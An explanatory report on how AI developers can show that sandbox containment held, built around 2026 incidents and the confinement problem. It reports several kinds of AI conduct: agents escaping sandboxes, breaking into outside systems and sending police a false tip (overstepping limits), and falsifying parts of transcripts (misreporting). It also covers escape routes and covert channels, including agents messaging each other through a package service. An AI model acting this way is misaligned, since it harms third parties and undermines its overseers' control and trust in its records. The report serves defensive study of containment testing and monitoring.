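# How an AI developer can show that a containment or access restriction has held

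## What it means to show that a restriction has held

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) keep some of their systems behind barriers. They test models in computing environments with no internet connection, and they limit which employees and programs can reach an unreleased model or the files that hold it. To rely on such a barrier, or to ask others to rely on it, a developer needs evidence that nothing crossed it during a stated period. It is hard to produce evidence that something did not happen. Computer security researchers faced this problem in the early 1970s, with programs far simpler than today's models. OpenAI and Anthropic faced it again in the summer of 2026, when they discovered that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organizations' systems.

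### Terms

*Containment* means keeping a program, and whatever it produces, inside a defined computing environment. A web browser, for example, lets a page's code draw on the screen but not read files on the computer's disk unless the user picks one. An *access restriction* is a technically enforced rule about which people, accounts or programs may reach a model, a file or a system. An office might, for example, let only three accounts open its payroll folder. AI developers also restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company recently cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

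Developers usually contain a model in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where it can run code without reaching other systems. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an environment in which an untrusted application has only essential permissions and usually can't access the file system or the network. Which permissions are essential depends on the work. A model that writes software needs to get software packages from somewhere, so most sandboxes have at least one permitted opening.

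A *path out* is any route, permitted or not, by which something could cross the boundary. An *indirect path* is a path out that runs through a permitted service that can itself reach further. A *leak* occurs when data, commands or access cross the boundary in a way the restriction forbids, whether or not harm follows. For example, it is a leak if a model fetches a harmless public web page from a sandbox that should have no internet access.

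The evidence comes largely from *transcripts*, each of which records one model run, including the prompt, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. A *monitor* is a program or person that examines activity or records for signs of a leak. It is usually a program because a single run can be very long. The runs in which Claude, Anthropic's model, broke into outside systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

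### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) escaped the sandbox of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and reached the public internet. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol in its technical report on the incident. From July 8 onward, agents got past the sandbox's network isolation through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

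Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later. Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, and had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies the connection was open, so there was no barrier to break. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

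### Closed by design, no leak found, no leak occurred

A developer can make three similar-sounding claims about a barrier: "we designed it to be closed", "we found no leak", and "no leak occurred".

The statement about design concerns intentions, so documents can show whether it is true. OpenAI could have made it truthfully, because its research environment sent package requests to an internal mirror so that sandboxes would not contact public sources directly. Anthropic also intended its evaluations to run without the internet and said so in the prompts, but in both cases the barrier was open.

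How much "We found no leak" tells readers depends on how thoroughly the developer looked, and a developer that hasn't looked at all can say it truthfully. Anthropic could have said it on any day from January until it began its review on July 23, although Claude had by then attacked four outside targets. In August the company made a more careful statement, which specified the runs it covered and disclosed faults in the sandboxes. Anthropic reported that in recent internal evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, it "found no examples" of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden external resources. It also reported finding misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

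"No leak occurred" is a claim about what happened, and nearly everyone who asks for evidence wants to know whether it is true. A developer's management needs to know this to decide whether testing can continue. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. Developers and test partners need this information from each other because each controls part of the setup. In the Irregular case, neither knew that the connection was open.

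Affected organizations ask more urgently whether a restriction has held. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and, as The Decoder reported, had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. In a separate case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on July 18, and Anthropic did not discover this until September 28. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

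The European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information in October and plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU. A company that answers "no" is claiming that no breach affected any of them, which is a much stronger claim than that it knows of none. The public has to rely mostly on the companies' own announcements and press coverage. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) discussed the two disclosures together and said they raised new questions about how laboratories secure their test environments.

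A developer cannot establish by observation alone that no leak occurred, although one confirmed leak would disprove it. A network log can be clean even though data leaked over a route it does not cover, and a transcript can be clean even though a leak occurred in another run. Stolen information also does not go missing, because the original stays where it was. Lampson (1973) points out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that a customer whose program works badly has the wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a customer whose program leaks confidential data will generally have no indication of it.

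### What the inference needs

The developer has to argue that the restriction held, and it can do so in two ways. It can argue that nothing could have crossed the barrier because every path out was closed. This requires a complete list of paths out and a barrier that tests have shown to be closed. Or it can argue that anything that crossed would have left a trace, that somebody would have noticed it, and that there was no trace. This requires detection that would have caught a leak, and records that are complete and unaltered.

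OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, which would have looked sufficient to anyone checking only a short list of paths. OpenAI later concluded that the restriction fell short because agents could reach and exploit shared services that had their own onward connections. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped to find the open connection sooner, and it now wants partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Repeating the check matters because a closed barrier can later open, and OpenAI's report describes how such gaps develop through several unrelated changes over days or weeks.

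The absence of alerts is evidence that a restriction has held only to the extent that a leak would have triggered one. This depends on the detection probability, the chance that the developer would have noticed a leak had one occurred. The 2026 cases give little reason to assume that this probability is high. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8, but the alert that led to the discovery did not come until July 19, although there had been earlier warning signs. When Anthropic contacted the organizations that Claude had broken into, the two it could initially reach had not noticed anything.

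Records can also be false or incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale, and that the datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI's own report states that no tampering attempt OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, or both could be true of the same record, since an unaltered log can still misdescribe what an agent did. A few false entries matter little when reconstructing an attack by some 700 agents, but they could matter a great deal for a claim that nothing happened,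 because a leak may take up only one line of a log.

Developers tend to decide where to look for leaks by asking where a leak was possible, so a mistake in the list of possible paths undermines both arguments. Anthropic's first review covered the runs in which the company believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and the fourth incident occurred in a set of runs that the review left out. Sometimes one argument can make up for a gap in the other. For example, a monitor that watches all outbound traffic may catch a leak over a path that nobody listed.

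### The confinement problem

Listing the paths has been difficult for more than fifty years. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, considered a customer who runs someone else's program. The customer has to give the program data, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called constraining a program in this way the *confinement problem*. An AI developer with a model in a sandbox is in much the same position, except that the developer often worries about the model's actions as well as its messages.

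Some of the leaks that Lampson listed are obvious. The program could remember the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Others are harder to foresee. A program that alternates between heavy computing and idleness changes the speed of the whole machine, and a second program can detect the change. In a simple version from UNC course notes, the sender computes for a fixed interval to signal a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to signal a 0. Other work on the machine makes the signal noisy, but the message can still be recovered if it has enough redundancy.

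Lampson reserved the term *covert channel* for routes like this last one, which nobody intended to carry information. Current usage is wider. NIST defines a covert channel as any unintended or unauthorized channel within a system that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the security policy without exceeding their access authorizations. Because no permission check fails, a list of refused requests won't reveal the channel. Something close to this happened in OpenAI's evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to do it.

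Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation. A confined program that calls no other program cannot leak, but it can do little, since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. His more practical rule, transitivity, was that if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. OpenAI's package service broke this rule because agents could call it, it could reach the outside, and its flaws made it untrustworthy.

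Even with a trusted program, someone has to find and block every channel that others could exploit. Lampson thought there were surprisingly many, though a finite number, and doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The examples in the note were only those Lampson had been able to think of. A modern research cluster is much more complex than such a system, with its shared caches, package servers and cloud accounts.

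In one of the 2026 cases, the route to the internet was a flawed service, and in the other it was an open connection. Neither required a covert signal in the machine's workload. A developer with limited time should probably check for flawed services and open connections first. However, the known leaks are only those that somebody noticed, and a slow covert channel is the kind least likely to be noticed.

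Steven Lipner, replying to Lampson in 1975, judged that closing every such channel seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to Purdue University lecture slides that summarize his paper. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information a channel can carry. Similarly, the US government security control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31* calls for an analysis that identifies potential covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth.

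How much bandwidth is tolerable depends on what the barrier protects. At one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key would cross the barrier in a little over four minutes, while one terabyte of model weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years.

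## Stating the claim and listing every path out

A developer claiming that a restriction held should specify the boundary, runs and dates the claim covers, and how large a leak it has decided it can tolerate. If the developer says only that "the sandbox held", someone who finds a strange entry in a network log cannot tell whether it contradicts the claim or concerns another system, another week or traffic the developer had allowed.

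### What a testable claim contains

Most environments have several nested boundaries, so a developer claiming containment has to specify which one held. OpenAI ran its agents in containers inside virtual machines, with network controls around both. OpenAI reports that on July 9 an agent gained full control of its virtual machine, and the network controls then blocked its attempt to reach the internet. Until the agent found a way past those controls, OpenAI could truthfully have claimed that it had not reached the internet, but not that it had stayed in its sandbox.

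The claim also needs a list of the runs it covers. Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, but Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that it had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Without that information, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a given run was reviewed, and the fourth incident came from runs that were not. A list of run identifiers would show which runs were included.

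Irregular, the evaluation partner, gave readers less to check. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but omits the number of simulations, so readers can't calculate how many incidents there were. Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence that any customer's systems were breached, but the organizations the models broke into were not its customers. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

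Dates matter because environments change. A claim about OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 would have covered at least three setups: the original package service, a rebuilt one from July 6, and the lockdown that began on July 20. A developer could infer little about one setup from evidence about another.

The definition of a leak should not depend on how the model got out. Axios corrected its first story on the Irregular cases because, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped" their test environment. The claim "no model broke out" would have been true even while models were attacking real companies.

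A leak is harder to define when some outside traffic is allowed. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated networks and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, reports that the institute meant to authorize attacks only on the simulated networks, but that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The institute later counted 19 actions by two companies' models as going beyond the test. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its environment reachable from the public internet, although there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. A developer making a claim about such a test has to decide in advance whether an unused opening counts as a leak.

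A developer that borrows a definition from incident reporting may leave some leaks out. In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the operator's controls. They treat an action as instructed if an adversary caused it by planting text for the agent to read. This helps establish whether an agent departed from its orders, but it is the wrong test for containment, because data sent out on an attacker's instructions have still left the sandbox. The agencies' separate "near-miss" category is more useful here, because a developer can use it to report serious refused attempts.

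The claim should also state the smallest leak that matters. A developer that only wants to protect model weights might tolerate a leak of a few megabytes, but for one that wants to protect outside systems from the model, a single completed request is too much. For example, one software package that Claude uploaded to a public registry ran on 15 outside systems.

### Direct routes and permitted services

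The developer starts the inventory of paths at the machine where the model runs, listing every connection the machine can open or accept, including DNS lookups. The developer then identifies what each permitted destination can reach in turn.

The list of direct routes should be short. Anthropic now asks partners that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model's own API (the interface through which programs send it requests). It also asks them to keep the API keys outside the sandbox. The US guidance recommends an allowlist, which names the only permitted destinations, and a monitored gateway that traffic must pass through, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A developer may need several such lists. OpenAI's network rules varied with the dataset or the type of work.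 Some runs had no internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or package installation, so a single list would have been wrong for some runs.

OpenAI gave each run a container with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the network separately. The containers got packages from an internal service that ran Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, and could fetch material from outside. Some runs could also use a web cache, which retrieved internet content under central rules. A container with only package access had a two-step route to the internet, first to the package service and from there to the outside.

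Agents first used the package service to reach outside addresses on May 26, six weeks before the July escape. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and removed the shared login from new runs. The rebuilt version came online early on July 6, and agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours later. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws, but agents could still reach a service that could reach the internet. An inventory should therefore include any path through such a service, even when nobody knows of a flaw in it.

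OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, except through a cached service that certain workflows need. The inventory should also list that service and note which way data can flow through it. In May, agents sent data out through the web cache, which was intended for fetching content, when they used it to create a repository on Hugging Face.

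### Storage, other runs, credentials and people

The package service, Artifactory, was also a path between runs. METR explains that it does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see what others were installing before any of them had sent a message. OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, when an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Any later message that another agent read was a leak if the boundary in the claim is around each agent, but not if it is around the whole research environment.

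For each shared store or cache, the developer needs to know which runs can write to it, which can read from it and how long the contents last. Two runs can exchange data through such a store or cache even if they don't run at the same time. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation run found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache.

Credentials are easy to miss because they don't appear on a network diagram. OpenAI gave many runs the same login for the package service, and with a shared login the service's records cannot by themselves show which run did what. The inventory should include every credential inside the sandbox and everything it opens. It should also allow for credentials that a model might find elsewhere, since one agent in May used a Hugging Face token that somebody had exposed publicly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue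 AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the US guidance on this point. Its monitoring covers the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters for an inventory too. (A full list of who holds access to a model or its copies is a separate task.)

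As part of their work, operators copy results across the boundary, change settings and choose the environment in which a run starts. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. The developer should also record who can change the boundary, including any software that can, because a change could open a path that isn't on the list. OpenAI concluded that it had to prevent workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries.

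### When two organizations share a sandbox

A developer can inspect its own machines, but when a partner runs the test, the developer depends largely on infrastructure it does not control, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out. Anthropic stated in its prompts that Claude had no internet access. This was a containment claim about machines Irregular had set up, and nobody had verified it.

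The companies and the press have described what went wrong in different ways. Anthropic wrote of both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which is a fault in what people expected, and a "misconfiguration", which is a fault in how somebody set up a machine. OpenAI, whose models also reached the internet in Irregular's tests, said the tests were intended to be isolated and blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available", but argued in the same post that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* reports that Irregular sometimes enables it deliberately.

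Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source familiar with the matter and quotes no document. In this account, the sandbox had internet access so that evaluators would get a realistic picture of what the models could do. The companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the internet-enabled tests to run.

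If the source is right, the connection was open on purpose and the developers were wrong about what they had ordered. If OpenAI's description is right, someone misconfigured the settings. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the companies all have reputations to protect, and Irregular's post is compatible with either version. A dated record of the intended and actual settings would show which is right. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for much of this in a letter to Meta, a third company whose model got out during an Irregular test. The office requested the sandbox's "intended isolation properties" and a specific description of the misconfiguration.

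The remedy depends on whether this was a mistake or a disagreement between the companies. Checking the settings before each run would catch a mistake but not a disagreement, because Irregular could have compared an open connection with its own plan for an open connection and found that they matched. Both companies need to check the settings against the same written statement, with one named person responsible for each path.

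The companies' plans partly do this. Irregular intends to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. According to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it has meanwhile cut off all internet access for the models it tests. OpenAI is reviewing how it and its partners agree on scope, internet access, isolation, credentials and stop conditions. Anthropic asks partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, so a prompt no longer misinforms the model if a connection turns out to be open.

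### A worked example

Suppose that a developer tests a model for 30 days, from September 1 to 30, 2026. It carries out 2,000 runs on its own cluster and 400 on a partner's machines. Afterwards it announces: "Throughout our September evaluation the model remained in a secure sandbox with no internet access, and we have no evidence of a leak." Nobody could refute this without first asking what "secure" and "leak" mean. A precise version might read:

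> From 00:00 UTC on September 1 to 24:00 UTC on September 30, 2026, none of the 2,400 runs on the attached list exchanged data with, or gained access to, any system outside its own virtual machine, except the model's API, the package mirror (downloads of listed packages only), the results store and the target machines assigned to that run. Any completed connection to any other system, or any file or message passed between runs, would be a leak, whatever caused it. We list refused attempts separately. The claim does not cover signals sent by changing the speed of shared hardware.

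A single entry in a firewall log could now disprove the developer's claim. The developer lists its evidence for each path out to find out whether it can support the claim.

| Path | What the rules permit | Evidence for September | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct internet connection | Nothing | Developer's firewall log for all 30 days; a refused test connection before each run | The 400 partner runs |
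| Name lookups | Internal names only | Lookup log from September 9 | September 1–8; the partner runs |
| Model's API | Prompts and responses | Log of every call | None known |
| Package mirror | Downloads from a fixed list | Download log; a separate firewall's log of the mirror's own connections | None known |
| Mirror's storage, shared by all runs | Reading only | Log of writes from September 12 | September 1–11 |
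| Credentials | One per run, valid only for the mirror | Record of credentials issued; mirror's login log | Credentials left by mistake in the software installed on the machines |
| Operators | Three people may copy files from the results store | Record of each copy | Contents of the copied files |
| Partner's target machines | Contact with the assigned run | Partner's written configuration, dated September 1 | Any network log |
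| Other runs on the same hardware | Nothing | Settings that give each run its own virtual machine | Timing signals, which the claim excludes |

The developer cannot support the claim for all 2,400 runs. It has only a written configuration for the 400 runs on the partner's machines, which shows what the partner intended. Suppose that 700 of the other 2,000 runs began before September 12, when the developer started logging writes to the mirror's storage. That leaves 1,300 runs, or 54% of the total, with logs for every network and storage path in the claim. The developer's *coverage*, the share of the relevant runs, paths and time that its records include, is much lower than "throughout our September evaluation" suggested.

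The developer can still close some of the gaps. If it kept copies of the installed software and of the files that operators took out, it can search them for stray credentials and forbidden data. The partner's cloud provider may hold traffic records. The developer cannot now log the first eleven days of writes to the mirror. Unless it finds another trace of them, such as file creation dates in the mirror's storage, it should leave those 700 runs out of the claim.

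## Testing and proving that the barrier is closed

A list of the paths out of a sandbox records what the developer's rules permit. To check whether the machines enforce those rules, the developer has to read the settings and then try to cross the boundary. For a few small pieces of software, computer scientists have gone further and proved that certain leaks are impossible. Test results and proofs both hold only under certain conditions, which can change within weeks in an AI sandbox.

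### Checking the settings before each run

Shortly before each run, the developer first compares the machines' settings with the written claim. It should read the firewall rules, network routes, credentials and permitted destinations from the running machines, because a configuration file shows only the intended settings. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware, can confirm some of them. By its own account, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense before the Irregular incidents, the configuration of the environment, so one wrong setting was enough to expose outside systems.

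A design review can miss errors in how the machines are set up, so the machines need to be checked too. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test how well models can hack, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A misconfiguration still gave the tested models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute's own review had missed the error.

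### Trying forbidden connections from inside

A settings check can't reveal a path missing from the list or a rule the software fails to enforce. The developer therefore starts the sandbox exactly as it would for a real run and uses the model's own account to request a page from an outside server that the developer controls. In the Irregular cases, one such request would have gone through and revealed the open connection before Claude attacked anyone.

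The developer should check both ends of the connection. If the sandbox reports an error but the outside server has logged a request, data left the sandbox and only the reply failed to get back. The developer should also send the same request from a machine with internet access. If that fails too, the server may be down, and the failure inside the sandbox is not evidence that the barrier is closed.

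For the September evaluation in the example above, the tests might look like this:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | What a refusal shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the developer's outside server | The firewall blocks this kind of connection to this address | Other addresses and kinds of connection; routes through permitted services |
| Look up an outside name | The internal name server does not pass the request on | Other name servers within reach |
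| Ask the package mirror for an unlisted package | The mirror enforces its list for ordinary requests | Requests that exploit a flaw in the mirror |
| Write a file to the mirror's storage | This run's credential does not allow writing | Other credentials; signals that need no writing, such as a pattern of downloads |
| Use the run's credential on another service | That service rejects it | Services nobody tried; credentials the model finds elsewhere |
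| Contact another run's machine | The network separates these two machines | Signals through shared services or hardware |

A refused request shows only that the barrier blocked that kind of request from that account at that time. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent tried to get outside material through the package service on May 8 and failed, but other agents succeeded through the same service on May 26. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Anyone who treated those failures as test results would have concluded that the service was closed, but agents reached the internet through it about 35 hours later.

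### Asking the model to escape

A script tries only the routes its author thought of, so Anthropic asks its partners to have the tested model look for a way out before they begin an evaluation. This is one of the practices Anthropic set out on August 31, 2026, along with the default ban on internet access and the configuration check before every evaluation. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

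The model first analyzes the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. The partner then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the trial, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox that would contain the model if it escaped the first.

If the model escapes, the partner knows that the barrier has a hole. If it doesn't escape, there may be no hole, or the model may have run out of time, or it may have found a hole and did not reveal it. Anthropic recommends long trials because partners may repeat an evaluation thousands of times. An escape that works once in 1,000 runs would probably not show up in ten trial runs, but it probably would in an evaluation of 2,000 runs.

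Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The OpenAI agent that tried to get out on May 8 had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. A trial escape in a working environment may therefore understate how hard a model will try to get out when something breaks.

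Before the incidents, Anthropic was already using models to probe its own sandboxes, as it had since developing Claude Mythos Preview. It concedes that its security work overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Nobody had used models to probe the environment with the open connection.

### Repeating the tests

A check before a run shows whether the barrier is closed at the start, but a run can last more than a day, and somebody could change a firewall rule in that time. To cover the rest of the run, the developer can use a prober, a small program that attempts forbidden connections on a schedule and raises an alarm if one succeeds.

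How often a developer should test depends on the shortest opening it wants to catch. If an opening lasts *g* hours and the tests are *T* hours apart, the chance that a test falls within the opening is *g/T*, if *g* is smaller than *T*. Provided the tests try the right path, daily testing has a 25% chance of catching a six-hour opening, and hourly testing is certain to catch it. The prober also has to run under the same rules as the model. Where the rules vary between workloads, as OpenAI's did, a prober in one kind of sandbox could find it closed on every test while another kind is open.

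OpenAI plans to add automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work, along with tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test the security of its research environments. These tools will look for weaknesses in software components, supporting services and configuration together, whereas earlier tests often examined one system at a time. OpenAI's existing security teams are making the first assessments, and the company is working toward more autonomous and continuous testing.

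Any change to the boundary, such as a software update, a new firewall rule or a repair, calls for a new test. After a repair, the test needs to include a fresh search for ways out. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the day after the rebuilt package service came online. Repeating the known attacks before resuming would probably not have prevented the July escape, because OpenAI had blocked those attacks and the agents found another flaw.

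### Reactor buildings and the known-leak test

So far, a good result has always meant that nothing happened. A broken test would produce the same result, so the developer also needs to show that its tests and monitors can detect a leak. Nuclear engineers have a standard way of doing this.

A water-cooled power reactor sits inside a containment, a structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the cooling system breaks. Some air always leaks out, so each US plant has a limit, written *Lₐ*, on the percentage of the air inside, by weight, that may escape in 24 hours at the highest pressure calculated for a severe accident. *Appendix J to Part 50* (2011), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule that dates from 1973, requires operators to measure this leakage.

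The operator pumps air into the building, disconnects the pumps and waits at least four hours for the temperature and pressure to settle. The test then normally runs for 24 hours. The NRC's *Containment Integrated Leak Rate Test Surveillance* (1985), a procedure for inspectors, requires readings of pressure, temperature and humidity at least every hour. A change in temperature alters the pressure even if no air escapes, so the operator uses all three readings to calculate the leakage. The operator then fits a straight line to the data to average out the noise. The leakage rate must be below 0.75 *Lₐ* to pass.

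A low reading could also come from a faulty instrument, so the NRC requires a second test. In one common method, the operator lets air out through a valve at a known rate, *L₀*. If the first test measured a leakage of *Lₘ*, the instruments should now show about *L₀ + Lₘ*. The operator accepts the new reading, *L꜀*, only if

|*L꜀* − (*L₀ + Lₘ*)| ≤ 0.25 *Lₐ*.

Suppose the limit is 0.10% a day, the first test measured 0.02%, and the operator adds a leak of 0.10%. The instruments should now read 0.12%, and anything from 0.095% to 0.145% is acceptable. If they still read 0.02%, they cannot detect a leak as large as the limit, so the first measurement is not evidence that the barrier meets it.

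The engineering firm Gilbert Associates reported a test of a building's leakage at two pressures, in which a 12-hour controlled leak followed each 24-hour measurement. At the higher pressure, the measured leakage was 0.0090% a day, plus or minus 0.0207%, against an allowed 0.0749%. The margin of error was larger than the measurement, so the engineers could not tell whether the building leaked at all, but even the top of the range, about 0.03%, was well under the limit. An AI developer that has stated the smallest leak that matters can similarly aim to show that any leakage is below that size, rather than exactly zero.

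The developer can make a copy of the sandbox with no model in it and deliberately remove one firewall rule. The usual connection tests should report an opening. The developer then sends a harmless, marked file through the opening to its own outside server. If the file arrives and the firewall log has no entry for it, the log does not cover that path. If the log has an entry but nobody gets an alert, the fault is in the monitoring.

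The developer should repeat this on every path it claims to watch, with smaller and slower transfers each time, down to the smallest leak it claims it can detect. The staff who respond to alerts should not know when to expect a test. If they notice 18 of 20 staged leaks on a path, they have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a similar leak there, though a model trying to hide its traffic could be harder to catch. Planted records can similarly test a search of old logs. Anthropic's new classifier is supposed to block an escape attempt before it runs, end the task and alert a human. A staged attempt would show whether it does.

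The NRC also wants to know the building's condition before anyone prepared it for the test. Operators may not make repairs between the pre-test inspection and the test, and they must close valves in the normal way, without tightening them afterwards. If they do repair a leak beforehand, they add back to the result the leakage that the repair removed, to estimate how the building had been performing in service. Inspectors check that nobody has put up extra barriers for the test.

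An AI developer whose morning check finds an open connection should likewise record that it was open before closing it. Closing it protects the next run, but it may also have been open during earlier runs, and a reader couldn't tell that from a log entry of only "check passed after correction." The developer should then look for other evidence about those earlier runs.

The comparison is limited because air presses on the whole building at once and escapes through holes nobody has listed, whereas connection tests cover only the routes somebody chose. A model told to escape is more like the air because it can find unlisted routes, but it can also miss some. Reactor engineers also know how much pressure the building must withstand. The nearest equivalent for a sandbox is the most capable model the developer will run there, with the same safeguards switched off and at least as much time as the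 longest run.

### Proving that nothing can cross

Testers can make only a limited number of attempts, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible one, including those nobody has thought of, once someone has defined exactly what must not happen. The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the classic definition, which they called *noninterference*, in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

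To state this precisely, let *w* be any sequence of commands given to a system by all its users. Delete every command that came from the first group and call what remains purge(*w*). The system has the property if, for every possible *w*,

what the second group sees after *w* = what the second group sees after purge(*w*).

Here the first group is the model in the sandbox, and the second is everyone outside. If the equation holds, nobody outside can tell whether the model did anything. Any difference they can observe violates the equation, whether it comes from an open connection, an error message or a full disk. The developer therefore doesn't need to list every path out of the sandbox, as long as the mathematical description of the system includes everything an outsider could observe.

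A useful model has to send its answers somewhere, so no working sandbox fully meets this definition. A later version, *intransitive noninterference*, allows specified exceptions. For example, a developer could allow the model to send data to a gateway and the gateway to send data to the internet, but bar the model from reaching the internet directly. A proof would then show that all the model's traffic goes through the gateway, but the gateway could still forward something it shouldn't. OpenAI's package service was such a gateway. Even with a flawless proof about the sandboxes around it, the agents could still have exploited flaws in the service itself.

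The best-known proof of this kind is for the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a variant of intransitive noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked the proof. They assumed that all programs running on the kernel were malicious and worked together, and that the attacker knew the code and configuration of the entire system. Under the proof's other assumptions, such programs cannot use the kernel's storage to learn anything the policy forbids them to know.

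The work took about 51 person-months. It built on an earlier proof that the code does what its specification says, which had taken roughly 25 person-years. The later work also revealed information paths that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, deleting an object could carry information from one partition to another. To prevent this, the researchers restricted how the system may be set up, then proved that the restriction was sufficient.

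That restriction is one of several assumptions about configuration. The initial settings also have to match the policy, and all hardware interrupts except the timer have to be off. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the hardware has to work correctly, and so do about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of startup code. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or well behaved.

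Timing is the largest omission. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, but the seL4 Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." The proof therefore does not cover Lampson's program that signals by alternating between work and idleness. Researchers are trying to extend the proof to leaks through processor state such as caches. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) says this effort relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, so it too will depend on how the chips behave.

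An AI cluster violates several of these assumptions. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the seL4 proofs currently apply to a single processor core, but AI servers have many cores and also contain accelerator chips that access memory directly. Address translation for devices can confine these chips to their own memory, but none of the kernel's verified configurations accounts for it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

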